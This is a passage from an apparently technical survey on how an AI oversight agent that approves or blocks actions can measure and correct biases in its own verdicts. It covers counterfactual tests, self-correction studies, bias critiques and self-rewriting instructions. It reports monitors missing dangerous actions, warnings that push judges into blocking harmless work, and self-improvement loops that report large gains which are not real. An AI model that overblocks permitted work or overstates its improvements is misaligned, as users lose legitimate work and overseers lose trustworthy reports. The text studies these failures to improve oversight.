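Changing one feature of a case and asking again is therefore a better test for bias than reading the agent's reasons, because it measures the feature's effect on the verdict whether or not the agent mentions it. The reasons are still useful for deciding what to change. The overseers' complaints about unnamed restaurants led to an easy fix that cut the odds of a wrong rejection by about two thirds, but it took a second round of verdicts to measure how much of the problem remained.

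Take the bias in the month's example, where the agent was too lenient after a user had approved something similar. The agent could select 400 past cases in which the earlier approval clearly did not cover the new action, and make a copy of each without that approval. It would then judge both versions in new conversations, without seeing its old verdict or reasons. Suppose the verdict differs in 40 cases. In 32 the agent approves only the version with the earlier approval, and in 8 only the version without it. Random error should produce about as many changes in each direction, and McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues use, measures how far the counts $b$ and $c$ depart from this:

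$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(32-8)^2}{40} = 14.4.$$

The earlier approval raised the approval rate by six percentage points, or 24 cases in 400. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand tests.

Like the consistency checks described earlier, this test needs no outcome labels, so it is especially useful for blocked actions, which have no outcomes because they never ran. An agent can also test many features. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model read roughly 30 cases and suggest features, then tested the suggestions on hundreds or thousands of cases. To avoid false discoveries, they divided the usual 5% significance level by the number of features. With 50 features, each result would need less than a 0.1% probability of arising by chance, and the example above would still pass.

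Someone must first decide that the feature is irrelevant, and the agent's own opinion on that may be part of the bias. For example, if a user's earlier approval covered the new action, the verdict should change when the approval is removed. Edited cases can also look unnatural, as when Arcuschin's software gave a loan applicant named Miguel Garcia a Hindu affiliation. Mayne and colleagues avoided this by comparing real cases that differed in at most two features. An agent with a large record could do the same, though real cases may differ in ways the record does not capture.

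The test also cannot find an error that affects both versions equally, such as a belief that a destructive database command is harmless.

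## Experiments on whether a second look corrects a verdict

An agent that doubts one of its verdicts can look at the case again and give a second verdict. The second look may fix a wrong verdict, but it may also break a right one. If a share $a$ of the first verdicts are right, and the second look fixes a share $r$ of the wrong ones and breaks a share $b$ of the right ones, accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)\,r - a\,b.$$

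Reitich (2026) explains in *Correction and Corruption* that the formula is exact for any set of cases because only fixes and breaks can change the number of right verdicts.

### The break-even point

Suppose a judge with 90% accuracy reconsiders 1,000 verdicts, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. If it reverses 2% of the right verdicts, it adds 18 errors, so it must correct more than 18 of the wrong ones to improve its accuracy. In general, this judge must correct wrong verdicts at more than nine times the rate at which it reverses right ones. If it reverses more than 100 of the right verdicts, or about 11%, its accuracy will fall even if it corrects all the wrong ones.

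Break-even gets much harder to reach as accuracy rises. The agent in the month's table was right in 9,862 of 10,000 cases. If a second look made 1% of those correct verdicts wrong, it would add about 99 errors, and the agent would have to fix about 99 of its 138 original errors to break even.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult sets of questions. With CoVe, a method in which the model writes and answers questions to check its own draft, the model fixed 40.8% of wrong answers and changed 7.5% of right ones to wrong. With RARR, which looks up outside evidence, those rates were 47.1% and 4.5%. At these rates, a judge that started at 90% accuracy would lose 2.7 percentage points with CoVe and gain 0.7 with RARR.

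The formula counts all errors equally, which can mislead an oversight agent. Suppose the agent reconsiders only its 258 blocks, of which 98 were false alarms. More than a third of these verdicts are wrong, so a review can easily correct more of them than it spoils. If the agent fixes 30% of the false alarms and wrongly reverses 5% of the justified blocks, it removes 29 errors and adds 8. But each of those 8 is a miss that lets a dangerous action run. If a miss is fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm, the 8 misses do as much harm as 120 false alarms, which outweighs the benefit of removing 29.

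### Self-correction in 2023 and since

In 2023, language models usually failed to improve their reasoning by reviewing their own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had four models answer questions, review their answers and answer again, with no outside information. After two rounds, every model was less accurate on every set of questions than it had been at first. The first round alone lowered GPT-4's score on school maths problems from 95.5% to 91.5% and GPT-3.5's score on common-sense questions from 75.8% to 38.1%.

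Earlier researchers had reported large gains, but their procedure used the correct answers to decide when to stop. A model that was already right could not change its answer, so $b$ was zero. With this procedure, GPT-4 rose from 191 right answers out of 200 to 195 by fixing four of its nine errors. Without the correct answers, it fell from 191 to 183. Reitich points out that we cannot tell from these totals how many errors GPT-4 fixed on its own. It could have fixed all nine and broken 17 right answers, or fixed none and broken eight.

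Huang and colleagues also identified two comparisons that a fair test needs. One is with a first attempt that gets better instructions. On a writing task with set requirements, self-correction had appeared to raise scores from 44% to 67%, but the instructions for the correction step described the task more fully than the original ones. With fuller instructions from the start, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%. The other comparison is with a majority vote that uses as many model calls. Copies of GPT-3.5 debating maths problems reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%. However, a vote doesn't remove a bias that recurs across answers, so a second look could still be worthwhile there.

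More recent results are mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models and counted fixes and breaks separately. A second look lowered accuracy in 10 of 28 tests on maths problems and 9 of 26 on causal inference. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, which most resemble a decision to approve or block, it did so in 20 of 28. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 17% to 43% on the maths problems, even though it broke 19% of its right answers, because it had so many errors to fix. Phi-4-reasoning-plus started with 1,220 right answers out of 1,319. It fixed 27 of its 99 errors and broke only 2.5% of its right answers, but that was 31 answers, so it ended slightly worse off. (About half of its first attempts had reached a limit on reasoning length, which may have affected the result.)

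The wording of the instruction for the second look matters too. Zhang tried five versions on 11 models, using the yes-or-no questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. Instructions that pushed harder for a change added more breaks than fixes.

A more promising approach is to reconsider only some answers. Zhang trained small classifiers on labelled cases to predict from the first answer whether a second look would help. Qwen2.5-7B initially scored 80.8% on the yes-or-no questions. Its score fell to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86.0% when a classifier chose which to revise. Zhang calls these results exploratory, and some classifiers chose far too few answers to revise. With one of them, Qwen3-Coder stayed at 56% on causal inference, when revising every answer would have raised it to 84%.

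### Errors in the model's own reply

A model may fail to fix an error because it doesn't know better or because it never starts to check. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these explanations by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains the error, such as a claim that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model replies to it. In the other, the error appears in the model's own reply, and the model carries on writing from there. If $A_{\text{user}}$ and $A_{\text{own}}$ are the shares of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer, the blind spot is

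$$1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}.$$

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its recovery rate when an error appears in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so these models often had the knowledge they needed to correct the error.

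Tsui attributes the blind spot to ordinary instruction data, which contain very few examples of a writer noticing and correcting a mistake. Reasoning models are trained on data with many such examples, and they had little or no blind spot. The blind spot is therefore probably a smaller problem for an oversight agent built on a current reasoning model.

The 64.5% also doesn't estimate how often models overlook their own natural errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Every case in the benchmark starts with an error, so the scores don't measure how often a model changes a right answer to a wrong one. A word like "Wait" might also cause such changes, which the models in Huang's study often made when asked to review their work.

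### Why stronger models may fix fewer errors

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested three older models on 500 maths problems each, then asked them to check the solutions they had got wrong. DeepSeek-Chat solved 94% of the problems and fixed 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5 solved 66% and fixed 45 of 168 errors (27%), and Claude 3 Haiku solved 70% and fixed 43 of 148 (29%).

Li suggests that stronger models make fewer careless slips, so their remaining errors are deeper. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, which more often came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly. A model that misreads a problem once will probably misread it again.

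The evidence for this is thin. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so its true fix rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two models' rates. The models also classified their own errors. Zhang's results on similar problems include a counterexample, in which a distilled DeepSeek model that started at 80% accuracy fixed 48% of its errors, while Llama 3.1 8B, which started at 17%, fixed 35%. If Li is right, though, accurate agents have fewer errors to fix and also fix a smaller share of them. At the fix rates Li measured, a second look would lower GPT-3.5's accuracy if it changed more than 13.6% of its right answers to wrong ones. For DeepSeek, the threshold is only 1.1%.

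Li also found that noticing an error and fixing it are largely separate. Claude 3 Haiku called only 10% of its wrong solutions incorrect, yet it fixed 29% when asked to check and correct them. An agent that reopens only the verdicts it judges wrong could therefore miss errors it would have fixed by deciding the case again.

### A warning beforehand or a critique afterwards

Biases might be easier to correct than reasoning errors. Yin and colleagues argue that a judge often has the knowledge to decide fairly but doesn't use it unless prompted. They tested two kinds of prompt on Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 26B, with 500 cases for each of seven biases. The first was a warning in the judge's instructions that named and described the bias. The second was a critique, in which the judge gave its verdict, analysed whether the bias had influenced it and then decided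 again.

They also replaced the judge's critique with one from a separate model trained to detect bias, introduced by Yang, Bao and colleagues in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025). The table shows results averaged over the three judges. As in the earlier table, the figures are the percentage of verdicts that were correct or, for position bias, consistent.

| Bias | No help | Warning | Own critique | Trained detector |
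|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 88.5 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
| Position | 83.7 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 72.9 |
| Majority opinion | 91.3 | 93.9 | 95.5 | 93.5 |
| Emotional tone | 83.8 | 86.0 | 87.2 | 86.0 |
| Authority | 67.0 | 82.7 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| Confident wording | 94.7 | 97.1 | 97.3 | 94.0 |
| Formatting | 94.7 | 94.1 | 97.1 | 92.5 |

The critique improved results for 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, all except gpt-oss-120b on position. The largest gain was 15 points, for Gemma on length. Some gains were tiny, such as two extra cases out of 500 for Claude on confident wording, but 20 improvements out of 21 are hard to explain by chance. The warning was less dependable, with 13 improvements, seven declines and one tie. However, it needs fewer model calls, because a critique adds two to every verdict, while a warning can stay in the instructions for later cases.

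Part of the critique's advantage may come from extra reasoning. The first prompt prohibited any explanation, while the critique prompt called for step-by-step reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that letting judges reason before giving a verdict, with no critique, made them more robust to every bias tested.

### The authority cases

The warning clearly beat the critique on authority bias, where the wrong answer cites invented research. Without either one, Claude Opus 4.6 got 106 of the 500 cases wrong. The critique fixed 28 of them and the warning fixed 62. The overall scores imply that the critique made none of the 394 right verdicts wrong and the warning made three wrong.

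In many of the cases the critique did not fix, Claude recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased. One question was what link Andrew Wakefield's discredited paper on autism had confirmed. Claude chose the answer that described a link between vaccination and autism. In its critique, Claude called the paper fraudulent but excused the verdict because that answer addressed the question more directly. The critique prompt was about the judge's motive, and a judge can have an innocent motive for a wrong verdict. An oversight agent should probably ask whether the action was dangerous instead of whether its earlier verdict was biased.

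The prompt also set a high threshold by instructing the judge to answer "No" in ambiguous cases. This probably explains why the judge corrected few wrong verdicts and overturned no right ones. With a looser instruction, it might have corrected more errors but also overturned some right verdicts.

Zero breaks in 394 cases is weak evidence that a second look is safe for a very accurate agent, because the true break rate could still be as high as 0.76%. At that rate, the month's agent would turn about 75 right verdicts wrong, while fixing errors at the critique's rate of 26% would correct only 36.

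### When nobody names the bias

The critique prompt named the bias that Yin and colleagues had planted in the cases, so the judge knew which one to look for. An agent reviewing its own record would first have to work out which biases it had, so the researchers tested Claude with two less specific critiques, one about "any systematic bias" and one with descriptions of all seven biases but no indication of which applied.

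The paper concludes that a general critique is nearly as effective as a specific one, but its figures suggest a larger difference. Averaged over the seven biases, the specific critique raised accuracy by 3.1 points, the list of all seven by 2.1 and the general question by 1.8. For length bias, the specific critique raised accuracy from 94.0% to 98.6%, while the general question raised it to only 94.8%. An agent can therefore expect some benefit from questioning its verdicts in general, and more if it has already identified the right bias.

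A judge may not find that diagnosis in its old reasons, because judges often leave out what swayed them, as *The Silent Judge* (2025) also found. In Yin's study, the judge saw its earlier choice without the reasons for it, so the critiques did not rely on them.

### Whose verdict it is, and where it appears

Yin and colleagues also checked whether Claude was defending its own verdicts. They described the first verdict as either Claude's own or another model's and kept everything else the same. Accuracy after the critique differed between the two descriptions by at most 0.8 percentage points on any bias. This seems to conflict with the 64.5% blind spot in Self-Correction Bench.

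Yin's test always presented the old verdict as text inside a new prompt and changed only the name of its author, while Tsui's test moved the error from the user's message into the model's own reply. Tsui therefore limits the conclusion to conversational role and does not claim that authorship matters. The research on self-attribution bias fits the same pattern, since a plain statement of authorship had little effect and the conversation format had a large one.

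The tasks also differed. Yin's judges were explicitly asked to look for bias, while Tsui's models got no such request when the error was in their own reply, and "Wait" may have worked partly as a substitute for one. Yin's judges also used their normal reasoning abilities, and the blind spot is small in reasoning models. Yin and colleagues did not test a critique that continued the judge's own reply, so their result does not show that such a review would be safe. Reviewing each old verdict in a new conversation, as suggested earlier, avoids this untested setup.

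### When the cue always points to the wrong answer

In all of these tests except the one for position, the misleading feature always accompanies the wrong answer, which is a serious weakness. A judge could score 100% on the authority test by always rejecting the answer with citations, without checking whether either answer was true. A higher score may therefore mean that the judge now ignores the misleading feature, or that it now penalizes answers that have it.

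Yang and colleagues built their length cases the same way. The right answer was a bare number, and the wrong one was a passage of reasoning about 70 times as long. When they trained a detector only on labels for whether each verdict was biased, it learned to treat shorter answers as right. Training it on about 1,670 written analyses worked better. On length, GPT-4o's accuracy as the judge rose from 71.6% to 76.4% when it saw only the detector's decision on whether its verdict was biased, and to 91.2% when it also saw the detector's reasoning.

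Even so, some of the gain may come from the shortcut. With the detector's help, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right answer in 92% of the length cases, up from 20%. But in 48% of all cases, it chose the right answer after getting an earlier version wrong, in which both answers showed full working. The detector may have checked the maths for it or led it to prefer the short answer. The detector also did not work reliably on Yin's three new biases, lowering scores in five of the nine combinations of judge and bias. It made all three judges less consistent on position, even though it had been trained on that bias.

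An oversight agent could easily overcorrect in the same way. In the month's example, 1,000 actions followed a similar approval from the user, and the agent missed 25 of the 50 dangerous ones. Suppose a warning about old approvals fixes 15 of those misses but makes the agent block another 5% of the 950 harmless actions, or about 48. A test containing only the dangerous actions would show the miss rate falling from 50% to 20% but none of the new false alarms. The trade may be worth making, but the developers would need to test harmless actions too to know they were making it.

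### Neutral cases and overcorrection

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) includes cases that can reveal overcorrection. In one set, the two answers had the same content but one also displayed citations, so the right verdict was a tie. For general-knowledge questions in this set, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time. When strictly instructed to ignore citations, it declared a tie every time.

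In another set, both answers reached the same correct conclusion, but the one with citations left out a necessary step. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 pairs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it every time without any warning, so there was no bias to remove. Under a fairly strict warning, Claude chose it only 71.5% of the time and called the other pairs ties, although the instructions allowed completeness as a tiebreaker. Under the strictest instructions, which required a tie whenever the conclusions matched, GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer only 2% of the time.

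The warnings did little harm where one answer was plainly wrong. Accuracy on those cases, which included some where the answer with citations was right, stayed at 93% or higher. The danger for an oversight agent is therefore greatest in closer cases, where a warning could make it refer to a person many decisions it would otherwise have made correctly.

Statistical corrections can also do harm. Xu and colleagues found that subtracting a judge's apparent preference for elaborate answers helped on a dataset designed to make worse answers look appealing, but hurt on SummEval and Nectar. The correction assumes that elaborate answers are no better on average. In their simulations, it began to do harm once the correlation between elaborateness and quality passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

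Another approach is to remove the misleading feature before the judge decides. Zhao and colleagues had the model rewrite both answers in a fixed format that left out citations but recorded the facts, the reasoning and any missing support. The model then judged the rewritten versions. The three commercial judges chose the more complete answer 97% to 100% of the time, at more than five times the cost of a single verdict. The model may have done some of the judging while rewriting, since it noted what was missing. Developers cannot remove every feature that might mislead an agent, because some are also relevant to the decision. For example, a user's earlier approval sometimes covers the new action, and an agent that never saw it would block work the user had already allowed.

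## Experiments in which models rewrite their own instructions

When an agent reconsiders a case, only that verdict can change. If it writes what it has learned into its instructions, the change affects every later case, including the ones it would have got right anyway. Researchers have tried this with models that act as judges, programs that edit their own code and small models that revise their own prompts. The models easily produced plausible changes but were much worse at telling which ones were worth keeping.

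### Learning While Evaluating

Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Experienced Judges*, tested a judge that revises its instructions as it works, without any outcome labels. The judge compares two answers to a question about an image. It keeps a set of general instructions, called a meta-prompt, and works through the cases in order:

1. It uses the meta-prompt to write instructions for the case at hand. If the question is where a photo was taken, for example, these might ask for visible evidence and penalise speculation.
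2. It follows those instructions and picks the better answer.
3. It reviews its own work, giving itself a score, a justification and tips for later cases.
4. After every four cases, it uses the four reviews to rewrite the meta-prompt.

In Learning While Evaluating, having the judge rewrite its meta-prompt after every case took more computation and did not reliably improve accuracy. Having it rewrite the meta-prompt after every eight cases worked less well, apparently because it had too much text to combine.

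In a selective version, the judge first decides each case twice under fixed instructions, with the answers in opposite orders. If the two verdicts agree, it keeps that verdict and learns nothing from the case. If they disagree, the case goes through the four steps above. The selective version costs 3.9 times as much as a single plain verdict, compared with 10.9 times for the full version.

The table gives results for GPT-4.1 on 1,247 cases from VL-RewardBench and 1,000 from Multimodal RewardBench. Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts when the judge sees each case once, and consistency is the share of cases in which swapping the order of the answers leaves the verdict unchanged. The share of cases the judge got wrong in both orders is the consistency minus the share it got right in both.

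| | VL: accuracy | VL: consistency | VL: wrong in both orders | MM: accuracy | MM: consistency | MM: wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions | 62.9% | 80.1% | 27.2% | 80.8% | 86.3% | 11.6% |
| Case-specific instructions, no learning | 66.1% | 72.7% | 19.8% | 81.5% | 86.5% | 12.3% |
| Learning from every case | 74.5% | 80.5% | 15.9% | 79.9% | 84.6% | 11.9% |
| Selective learning | 67.6% | 94.0% | 29.2% | 83.6% | 94.7% | 13.9% |

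On VL-RewardBench, selective learning raised consistency by 13.9 points but accuracy by only 4.7. It never revises a verdict that stays the same after the swap, so it could not correct the 27.2% of cases that the judge got wrong both times, and its accuracy could not exceed 72.8%. The version that learned from every case reached 74.5%, although it was hardly more consistent than the original judge. Consistency is therefore weak evidence that a verdict is right, even though an inconsistent pair must contain an error, as in the earlier $r/2$ bound.

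The selective version improved the judge's accuracy on the cases it reopened. The judge started at 50% on these cases, because exactly one of two conflicting verdicts is right, and the published figures imply that it ended at about 74% on VL-RewardBench. But about one in seven of the cases that became consistent on that benchmark became consistently wrong, as did more than one in four on Multimodal RewardBench. A developer who tracked only consistency would have counted these cases as repaired.

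Accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench fell from 80.8% to 79.9% when the judge learned from every case. A difference of less than a point could be chance, but the judge's tips clearly didn't help. One possible reason is that second looks have a higher break-even point when the judge is already more accurate. To break even, a judge that starts at 80.8% must fix its wrong verdicts at more than four times the rate at which it breaks right ones, while a judge that starts at 62.9% needs a ratio of only 1.7.

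Jwa and colleagues also ran TextGrad, a method that revises a prompt using labelled cases. It reached 73.0% on VL-RewardBench, well above selective learning, and cut the share of cases the judge got wrong in both orders to 13.4%. It scored 82.1% on Multimodal RewardBench, slightly below selective learning. Labels seem to have helped most where the judge made many consistent mistakes.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, selective learning added only about one point on each benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved far more, from 47.3% to 70.3% on one benchmark and from 54.0% to 82.3% on the other. However, given its consistency figures, Claude's original accuracy could not have been this low if it had always chosen one of the two answers. The original prompt probably often failed to produce a usable verdict, so some of the gain may not reflect better judgment.

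An oversight agent usually rules on a single action, so it has no pair of answers whose order it can swap. It could reword the request or reorder the files instead, but it would still miss any bias that affects every version the same way. For example, an agent that approves everything would never disagree with itself, so it would never revise its instructions.

### Tracking the share of each verdict

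*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a program that edits its own code. One part of the program does a task, and another part rewrites the whole program, including itself. In one task, the program read machine-learning papers and predicted whether a conference had accepted them. GPT-4o made the predictions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the edits. The researchers scored versions of the program on papers with known decisions. The program could not change how they scored versions or how they chose which ones to build on.

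Without being asked to look for bias, the program added code that counted how often it gave each verdict and warned when one verdict dominated. At one point it was accepting 99% of papers, and its accuracy was 49%, no better than chance. After the warning, it revised its instructions, its verdicts became more balanced, and its accuracy rose to 63%.

The correction did not last. The program's notes on its later versions make it possible to separate discrimination from the threshold. The table treats papers the conference rejected as the ones to detect, so a positive $c$ means the program was biased toward accepting papers.

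| Version | Accuracy | Share it accepted | Conference accepted: program agreed | Conference rejected: program agreed | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 63% | 25% | 38% | 88% | 0.87 | −0.74 |
| 64 | 61% | 53% | 64% | 58% | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| 66 | 52% | 94% | 96% | 8% | 0.35 | 1.58 |

Version 55 was too harsh and version 66 far too lenient. In its notes, the program attributed the swing to phrases such as "critical yet fair", and it next edited its instructions to say that it should reject borderline papers and aim to accept about 40%. These changes moved the threshold for acceptance. The program's ability to tell the two kinds of paper apart was low throughout and may have fallen, although with roughly 50 papers of each kind, the differences in $d'$ could be due to chance.

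Some edits probably did more than move the threshold. In an early version, the model wrote that it should be a "rigorous and critical" reviewer, which did not work reliably. Later versions required it to list a paper's weaknesses from a checklist before deciding. The best versions from five runs had a median accuracy of 71% on held-out papers, compared with 63% for an existing AI reviewer.

Counting verdicts worked here because about half the papers in the data had been accepted, so a 99% acceptance rate was clearly far too high. An oversight agent has no such target, since nearly all the actions it sees may be harmless. OpenAI's reviewer approved 99% of the actions it received, and that figure alone is not evidence of a fault. The month's agent blocked 2.6% of actions when 2% were dangerous, so its totals look almost right even though it made 138 errors.

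The check also misses biases that cancel out. An agent might be too lenient after an earlier approval and too strict with unusual commands, and still block about the right number overall. Counting verdicts separately for each kind of action would help only if the agent knew how many dangerous actions of each kind to expect. That requires labels, which may be biased. Zhang and colleagues point out that their program learns to reproduce past human decisions, so reproducing any unfairness in those decisions would count as accuracy.

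The same system did correct a more specific bias when it had labelled errors to study. It started from an existing grader of olympiad maths solutions that tended to give full marks or none. The revised instructions listed the grader's most common confusions, such as marking partial solutions as worthless, with a way to avoid each one. On the full benchmark, the revised grader correctly graded 43 nearly correct solutions, up from 13, and 72 partial solutions, up from 47. It became somewhat worse at recognising fully correct solutions, but overall accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. The full benchmark includes cases that the system had used while making its revisions. On separate test cases, accuracy rose from 67% to 70%.

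### The winner's curse

Suppose an agent writes four new versions of its instructions, tests each on 16 labelled cases and adopts the best if it beats the current version. Luck will probably have inflated the best score, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) calculated how large the effect should be and then measured it.

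Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the rewrites' true effects on accuracy, and $e$ the standard deviation of the random error that differs from one rewrite to another. If both follow normal distributions and the agent tests $K$ rewrites on fresh cases, the best score overstates the rewrite's true effect by an average of

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{s^2+e^2}, \qquad h^2 = \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

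The number $\kappa_K$ is the average value of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 when $K$ is 4. The best rewrite's measured lead over the average rewrite is therefore $\sigma\kappa_K$, and only a fraction $h^2$ of that lead is real.

For example, suppose the rewrites' true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the noise from testing on 16 cases has a standard deviation of 4. Then $\sigma$ is 5, and the best of four rewrites appears to beat the average by 5.2 points. Since $h^2$ is 0.36, 1.9 of those points are real and the other 3.3 are luck. If the average rewrite lowers accuracy by 4 points, the best one appears to raise it by 1.2, so the agent adopts it, but it really lowers accuracy by 2.1. With 256 cases, the noise falls to 1 point, and luck adds only 0.3 points to the best rewrite's apparent lead. That rewrite would then appear, on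 average, to lower accuracy by 0.7 points, and the agent would usually keep its old instructions.

The formula describes the best rewrite before the agent decides whether to adopt it. When most rewrites are harmful, luck inflates the scores of the adopted ones even more.

Harmful rewrites were common when Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions by topic, sorting messages to a bank and solving school maths problems. They scored every rewrite on 600 held-out cases. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites, depending on the model and task, were better than the instructions they were meant to replace. On average, later rewrites lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a stronger model to write the new instructions made little difference.

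In the main experiment, the researchers wrote down their hypotheses before the first run. In each of 20 rounds, a model proposed four rewrites of its instructions and adopted the best one if it beat the current instructions on a selection set, which stayed the same throughout. Across four combinations of model and task, the final instructions' score on the selection set exceeded their accuracy on held-out cases by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 cases, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. This reduction in the gap was statistically significant in three of the four combinations and narrowly missed significance in the other.

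The larger set also led to better instructions on some tasks. On question sorting, the smaller model's real gain rose from 13.7 points with 16 cases to 24.2 with 256. The larger set had no clear benefit on maths.

An oversight agent in use would start from reasonable instructions, which leaves less room for real improvement, though scores could still rise by chance just as much. Hu and Tang tested this situation by giving a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, a competent instruction from one of its earlier runs. The table also includes GEPA, a prompt optimiser that generates many candidates and returns the one that scores best on its selection set. GEPA started from its own best earlier program.

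| Method and task | Gain reported, 16 cases | Real gain, 16 cases | Gain reported, 256 cases | Real gain, 256 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own loop, question sorting | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Model's own loop, bank messages | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, question sorting | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, bank messages | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

With 16 cases, the model reported gains of more than ten points from its own loop when it had gained nothing. These figures average eight runs of the loop and five of GEPA, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but the overstatement is far too large to be noise.

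None of the tasks involved blocking dangerous actions, and the models were small. But the statistics apply to any system that keeps its best-scoring change, and an oversight agent would have more trouble collecting enough useful cases. If one action in fifty is dangerous, 256 randomly chosen actions would include about five dangerous ones. A rewrite that caught one more of them by chance would appear to cut the miss rate by 20 percentage points.

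### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If luck is the problem, an agent could require stronger evidence before it changes its instructions. Hu and Tang compared the simple rule, which adopts the best rewrite if it scores any higher than the current instructions, with three stricter rules. The first required the improvement to be significant at the 5% level on McNemar's test. The second chose the best rewrite on half of the selection set and adopted it only if it also won on the other half. The third used a pilot run to estimate how often rewrites help, and discounted each measured gain accordingly.

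Stricter rules led to better individual decisions. When the researchers used 16 fresh cases for each decision, decisions under the simple rule lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points, while those under the pilot-based rule raised it by 0.28.

The advantage disappeared over whole runs. With 16 selection cases, runs under the pilot-based rule ended 2.1 points below those under the simple rule, and runs that confirmed each choice on a second half ended 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically significant, but neither rule showed any sign of helping. McNemar's test did worst on question sorting, where it rejected so many good rewrites that the two models ended 7.4 and 12.3 points below the simple rule. On bank messages, where rewriting rarely helped, it rejected every rewrite with no loss in performance.

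One possible explanation is that the simple rule becomes stricter by accident. Suppose the agent adopts a rewrite whose score is eight points too high by luck. The agent tests later rewrites on the same cases, so a rewrite that doesn't share that luck must be about eight points better to replace it. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It protects the agent from many bad rewrites but may also make it reject some good ones. In one small experiment, they drew a new selection set every round, which removes the inflated score. The model then adopted 33 rewrites over three runs instead of 16, and its final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3.

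Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, is more optimistic about strict rules. His test works like a series of bets. It runs the old and new instructions on the same cases and ignores every case where both are right or both are wrong. The test starts with a stake of $E = 1$. Each time only the new instructions are right, $w$ is 1, and each time only the old ones are right, $w$ is 0. The stake changes by

$$E \leftarrow E\,\big(1 + \lambda(2w - 1)\big).$$

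Shawn sets $\lambda$ to one half, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The agent adopts the change as soon as the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, because they bring the stake to 25.6. Twelve wins and three losses bring it only to 16.2, so the agent would need more evidence.

If the new instructions are no better than the old, a win is no more likely than a loss, and the stake does not grow on average. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is therefore at most one in twenty. Like the confidence sequences described earlier, the test stays valid even if the agent checks the result after every case. But the limit applies to each change separately, so an agent that tests 100 useless changes could still adopt five of them on average.

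Shawn compared PACE with the simple rule on small Qwen models, using a selection set of 40 cases. In one experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random. The simple rule adopted between 13 and 21 changes per run, 72% to 100% of which brought no benefit in a separate check. PACE adopted fewer than one change per run. In another experiment, Shawn planted a harmful instruction whose removal raised accuracy by more than 50 points. PACE removed it and changed nothing else, while the simple rule also adopted useless or harmful edits. When the planted instruction was milder, accuracy rose by 14 points with PACE and 18 with the simple rule.

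The size of the available improvements probably explains much of the difference between the two papers. A gain of 50 points produces a quick run of wins, but Hu and Tang were mostly testing rewrites that helped a little or not at all. PACE needs at least eight more wins than losses to adopt a rewrite, which 16 cases rarely provide. In their test of single decisions with 16 cases, PACE almost never adopted a rewrite and gained 0.02 points per decision, which was still better than the simple rule's loss. With 128 cases, PACE gained 0.43 points and the simple rule 0.50. Hu and Tang also point out that an agent loses the 5% guarantee if it picks the best of several rewrites before testing or reuses the same cases from round to round.

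If an oversight agent is already accurate, this test requires many labelled cases. Suppose a rewrite would fix half of the month's 138 errors and cause no new ones. In a random sample, the new instructions would win about one case in 145, so the agent would need roughly 1,160 labelled cases to see eight wins. Labelling only the cases where the old and new instructions disagree would avoid almost all of that labelling, since the other cases do not affect the stake. With that saving, the strict rule may be worth using, because wrongly loosened instructions could let a dangerous action through before anyone noticed.

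### Measuring the gain on fresh cases

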